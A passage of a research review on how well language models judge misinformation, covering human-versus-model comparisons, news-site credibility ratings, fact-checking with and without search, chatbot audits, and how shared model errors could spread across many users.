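| A probe detects the truth, but the answers don't follow it | The model fails to use what it represents | The probe relies on superficial features of the text |
| The effect appears only with famous items or when the prompt names the experiment | Recall or imitation of published results | The new items are easier or harder than the famous ones |
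| Training reduces the bias, and d′ and c improve only on the claims it affected | The bias was causing those errors | Those claims had the most room for improvement |
| Training reduces the bias, but d′ on new claims stays the same | Something else limits detection | The training didn't carry over to this kind of claim |

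## How well models recognise misinformation in use, and when they spread it

Nobody has yet run the full experiment that would separate a model's biases from its other weaknesses. Researchers and journalists have measured how often models judge claims correctly, how often chatbots repeat false ones, and how the answers affect readers.

### People and models on the same questions

In *Who Detects Better?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 346 questions about misinformation to 251 people and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The questions covered five kinds of error, including common-sense errors, misleading wording and faulty logic. The models were generally more accurate than the people but did worse on assessments that required reasoning. If every question contained an error, as the dataset's name, "ErrorQuestionDataset", suggests, a person or model that objected to every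 question would also have scored well.

In a newer comparison, by contrast, people were slightly more accurate than the models. Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, tested four OpenAI models and a panel of 18 people from the University of Bristol on fact-checked posts from X. The panel was right 70.1% of the time, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, was right 67.2% of the time.

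The published scores imply that each model judged 61 posts, of which 44 were false and 17 true. The figures in the panel below are approximate.

| Judge | Accuracy | True posts accepted | False posts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 70.1% | 21% | 8% | 0.6 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.2% | 29% | 18% | 0.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 71% | 39% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 47% | 32% | 0.4 | +0.3 |
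| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 65% | 41% | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Calling every post misinformation would have scored 72%, more than any of the models. The panel came first largely because it was the most inclined to call posts misinformation, and it rejected about four-fifths of the true ones. GPT-3.5 came third on accuracy although it was, if anything, the best at telling true posts from false ones, as measured by d′. With only 17 true posts, the differences in d′ could easily be due to chance, so this test can't show whether people or models are better at this. The researchers also chose the panel from 25 volunteers partly for their success on the same labels, which favours the people.

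The models did much worse at interpreting the posts. On questions about intent and perception, which include recognising sarcasm, GPT-4 Turbo gave the panel's answer 23.8% of the time, while individual panel members agreed with the panel about 60% of the time. People again had an advantage because the panel's own answers were the standard, but the gap is still large. It could matter for misinformation because someone who repeats a myth to mock it isn't endorsing it, and a model that misses the sarcasm will misjudge the post. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

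### Rating news sites

Models can also judge the source of a story instead of the story itself. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites on criteria such as editorial standards and transparency.

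The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less successful with reliable sites. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% of them and GPT-4o mini 32%. All six models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

Loru and colleagues argue that the models rely on verbal associations rather than weighing evidence, partly because the models did nearly as well without seeing the homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 from the web address alone and 0.86 with the homepage text. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The keywords that models gave for their verdicts also support this view. "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" often accompanied a verdict of "unreliable", and two of the models treated "local news" as a sign of reliability. On this account, models have learned that right-wing rhetoric and misinformation often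 appear together, and they extend the link to legitimate right-leaning journalism.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. An outlet's reputation is good evidence of its reliability, so a librarian who recognises a newspaper's name doesn't need to read its homepage. The homepage may not reveal who owns the site or how it corrects mistakes. The keywords a model supplies with its verdict are also not a reliable guide to what produced the verdict. A better test would be to show models a reliable site's homepage under an unreliable site's address, and the reverse.

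When a site is too new for a model to have been trained on information about it, the site's reputation can't explain the model's rating. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from Llama 3.3. The model rated the Bluegrass Institute's site low because it "appears to be a think tank with a clear ideological bias", although the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers it highly credible. It gave migrationcenter.co.uk, a low-credibility site, a medium rating. These few examples can't show how common such guesses are. Declining to answer would be better than guessing. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024), an audit of eight models, found that larger models declined more often, giving insufficient information as the reason.

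Ordinary people don't judge the reliability of news sites very well. Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers assess Italian news sites by a fixed procedure, and had agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps. On the 27 sites that both groups assessed, the volunteers' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site but again rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers gave more weight to tone and writing quality, while the agents gave more to whether a site disclosed its owners, which is apparently why they made different mistakes.

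Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that a model can distinguish reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy to earlier text, because "it cannot represent truth in the first place". The experiment on news sites doesn't support so strong a claim. Researchers have repeatedly found activity inside models that distinguishes true statements from false ones, even when the model's answer didn't reflect it.

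### Fact-checking with and without web search

Fact-checkers often need information that is too recent for a model to have learned. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political claims with and without Google search results. They removed results from the fact-checking sites in their data so that the models couldn't look up the verdict. Search still improved accuracy considerably.

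Current models have far more knowledge built in, but they still do better with search. In *CommunityFact* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, every model without web access, whatever its size, scored below the weakest model that had it. Letting the models reason for longer didn't close the gap and made some of them worse. In *VeriTaS* (2026), a test that included claims from the first quarter of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest errors both with and without search, and it outperformed two systems built for fact-checking. Many of the models erred systematically, leaning towards the unfavourable rating, "Compromised".

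*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on information that had changed since their training. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23.3%). Missing knowledge is enough to explain most of these failures without any reasoning bias.

### Missing evidence or poor judgement

Search introduces new errors, because a model may find the wrong pages or misread relevant ones. Researchers can tell these two problems apart by keeping the model fixed and changing only the evidence.

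Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, did this with Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the model's accuracy on two small sets of claims, 63 from the open web and 55 from social media posts about the climate.

| What the model received | Web claims | Climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| The claim and passages from a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
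| The claim and the evidence chosen by human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main limit on accuracy, because they used the same model throughout. Letting the model search again when it was unsure raised accuracy on the web claims only to 47.6%.

But retrieval can't be the whole explanation. The model judged 81% of the web claims correctly with no evidence, so when it had poor passages it must have abandoned many verdicts that it could have reached alone. It may have judged badly, giving weak evidence more weight than its own good knowledge. It may also have been following its instructions. The study's prompts for other models asked how the claim related to the evidence and gave "Not Enough Information" as an option. If Claude's prompt was similar, that answer would often have been a fair response to useless passages, although it counted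 as an error. Separate counts of wrong verdicts and abstentions would help to settle this.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined both whether a model received the evidence it needed and whether it then reached the right verdict. They had a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 check 293 claims, first against small collections of relevant passages. A single search gave the model all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but it still got about 78 claims wrong. In 34 of these cases, it answered "not enough information" when the evidence supported or refuted the claim, and in 33 of those 34 it had all the evidence.

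In 15 of these cases, the model itself abstained. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict and the surrounding software overruled it. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a safety rule changed the answer to "not enough information". Someone looking only at the final answer might have wrongly blamed the search or excessive caution in the model.

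When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model search repeatedly didn't restore the lost accuracy. Both findings come from one small model, but they suggest that poor evidence and poor use of evidence each reduce accuracy enough to matter.

A model with a search tool might not read the evidence it finds. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna and several open models the same ten search results for each fact, then recorded how often a model answered without opening any of the pages. They also asked about both an outdated and a current version of each claim, so that a model inclined to say "yes" wouldn't look well informed. This design can distinguish cases where the evidence was unavailable from cases where the model could have opened it but didn't.

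### How often chatbots repeat false news

The best-known audits come from NewsGuard. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to The Decoder, Claude's rate was 10% and Gemini's about 17%, while Perplexity's rose from zero to almost half. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28%.

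The rise to 35% could have happened without the models' judgement getting worse. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. For example, a chatbot that repeats the falsehood in a quarter of its answers would repeat 17.5% of the falsehoods if it declined 30% of the questions, and 25% if it declined none. Web access also exposes a chatbot to pages that carry the false claim, and when the claim is new, these may appear before any correction.

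NewsGuard takes its prompts from its own catalogue of provably false claims, concentrating on controversial topics and common targets of malicious falsehoods. The January test used ten claims. These percentages therefore describe how chatbots respond to selected falsehoods, and the rates in ordinary conversations are probably lower. The audits also report only on false claims, so a chatbot that denied every claim, true or false, would get a perfect score.

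Results also depend on the language. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, also for NewsGuard, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. They counted a refusal to answer as a failure, so these rates aren't comparable with rates of repeating falsehoods.

Two audits published in late August 2026 gave quite different impressions. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. One was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a site in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that all six chatbots recognised this false premise, and that they challenged false narratives more often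 than four search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search results were less dependable, though this varied by product.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. More than one gave misinformation in response, both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the claims. Missing evidence is a less convincing explanation for the later errors because a correction was available by then, although the models may not have found it.

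The two audits may have had different results because of what the chatbots could find online, rather than because the models differed. Journalists cover state propaganda widely, so a chatbot with web access can often find a rebuttal. It may find much less about a fake image or a rumour about the royal family.

### From a false premise to an apparent confirmation

If a chatbot had answered the question about the monastery by listing Ukraine's possible motives, it would have accepted the premise without judging it. The user would have a fluent explanation of something that didn't happen. They might reasonably take it as confirmation, although it may contain nothing beyond their own question and the pages that spread the story. If they post the explanation online, another model may retrieve it, and the experiments with copied reports suggest that many models would count it as a further source.

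No study has followed a falsehood through this whole sequence, but there is better evidence about what people do with a model's verdict. In a 2024 study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by a language model. The model was good at identifying false headlines, yet its fact-checks didn't improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. The fact-checks could also increase belief in dubious headlines.

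False alarms do the most damage where true items are common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news sites are unreliable. A model with Llama 4 Maverick's false alarm rate would wrongly flag 315 of the 900 reliable sites. Even if it caught 97 of the unreliable ones, about three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. People would lose many good sources if they trusted every warning, and might start to ignore all warnings if they noticed the false alarms.

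A later study, *Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025), tested arguments instead of verdicts. It showed people claims along with arguments GPT-3.5 had written for and against each one. They judged 55% of the claims correctly on average, and a control group that saw only the claims did better. Perhaps a false claim gains more than a true one from an articulate defence. The study had only two people from each of six demographic groups in each condition, so the result is little more than a reason to run a larger experiment.

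Borah and colleagues also simulated conversations between pairs of models. Each model judged a claim, read arguments on both sides, tried to persuade its partner, and judged again. Pairs with the same demographic persona showed signs of an echo chamber. This supports the idea that one model can reinforce another's mistake, though the personas may have prompted the models to act out the group behaviour.

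### One model and many users

Suppose 1,000 people each misjudge 30% of claims independently. About 300 of them will be wrong about any given claim, and the majority will nearly always be right. If all 1,000 instead rely on the same model, which also misjudges 30% of claims, the average number of errors is the same, but on some claims almost everyone will be wrong. Asking a friend won't help with those claims, because the friend will probably have made the same mistake.

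The same thing can happen among several models. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the verdicts of n judges reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent judges would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 judges have a correlation of 0.3, the judges count as about 3.3 independent ones. Six models whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two.

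These correlations are illustrations, but the six models in the news-site study did err in the same direction. If one model rejects a publisher of reliable right-leaning news, the others may well reject it too. The shared lean towards "Compromised" in *VeriTaS* could have a similar effect. Models from different companies may make similar mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

Repeating the question to the same model is an even weaker check, because a bias would push its answers in the same direction each time, even if they varied somewhat. When Pavlíček and colleagues resent 293 requests unchanged, their model gave the same verdict on 273. They had set it to vary as little as possible, so a commercial chatbot would probably be less consistent.

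Human errors aren't independent either. The story about Iceland fooled many people at once, and members of a political party tend to favour the same falsehoods. But people with opposing politics often err in opposite directions, so some of their errors can cancel out in a mixed group. A widely used model with a consistent political lean would prevent this, even if it made fewer mistakes than the average person.

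### The case for relying on models

Biased models can still handle misinformation better than people or search engines do. In the study of 346 questions, the models made fewer errors than people did, and the agents that rated Italian news sites were at least good at identifying the unreliable ones. In the test of 50 psychological myths, models with a neutral prompt accepted far fewer of the myths than people do. In NPR's audit, a user who asked a chatbot was more likely to see a false narrative challenged than one who used a search engine.

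NPR didn't measure whether challenging falsehoods changed what users believed. Borah and colleagues cite research by Gabriel and colleagues in which models helped to counter misinformation through carefully designed interventions. DeVerna's result is consistent with this if the design of the intervention matters, since a verdict alone gives readers little to help them spot the model's mistakes.

Models' advantage over people also depends on the conditions. Most comparisons use isolated claims and neutral questions. The study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that models accepted false medical advice far more often when it was written in the style of a hospital note. Models were also far more likely to accept myths that came with a supporting passage. Someone who would have been fooled by the same material is no better off without a model, but few of the experiments tested people and models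 under the same pressure.

### How much of the error comes from bias

None of these comparisons, benchmarks or audits measures what share of a model's errors comes from a cognitive bias. Most count errors without varying anything that would trigger a bias. The experiments that do vary a trigger, such as the one on warm models, show how many errors it can add under test conditions. Estimating what share of chatbots' mistakes in use comes from that trigger would also require knowing how often it occurs in users' conversations.

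Some of the apparent errors aren't errors. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models examine 40 verdicts that the benchmarks counted as wrong. Both models attributed 38% of them to a mistaken or debatable label. The two agreed only moderately overall, and models may not be the best judges of such cases. Still, a small bias would be hard to detect with this much noise in the labels.

The models' rejection of right-leaning outlets is the closest thing to a measured bias in this evidence, because it is systematic and appears in all six models. But Loru and colleagues didn't calculate how many of the wrong verdicts would disappear if the models treated all political leanings alike. Anyone with the published ratings and the models' answers could do this by applying each model's error rate for centrist outlets to the right-leaning ones and counting the errors that remain.
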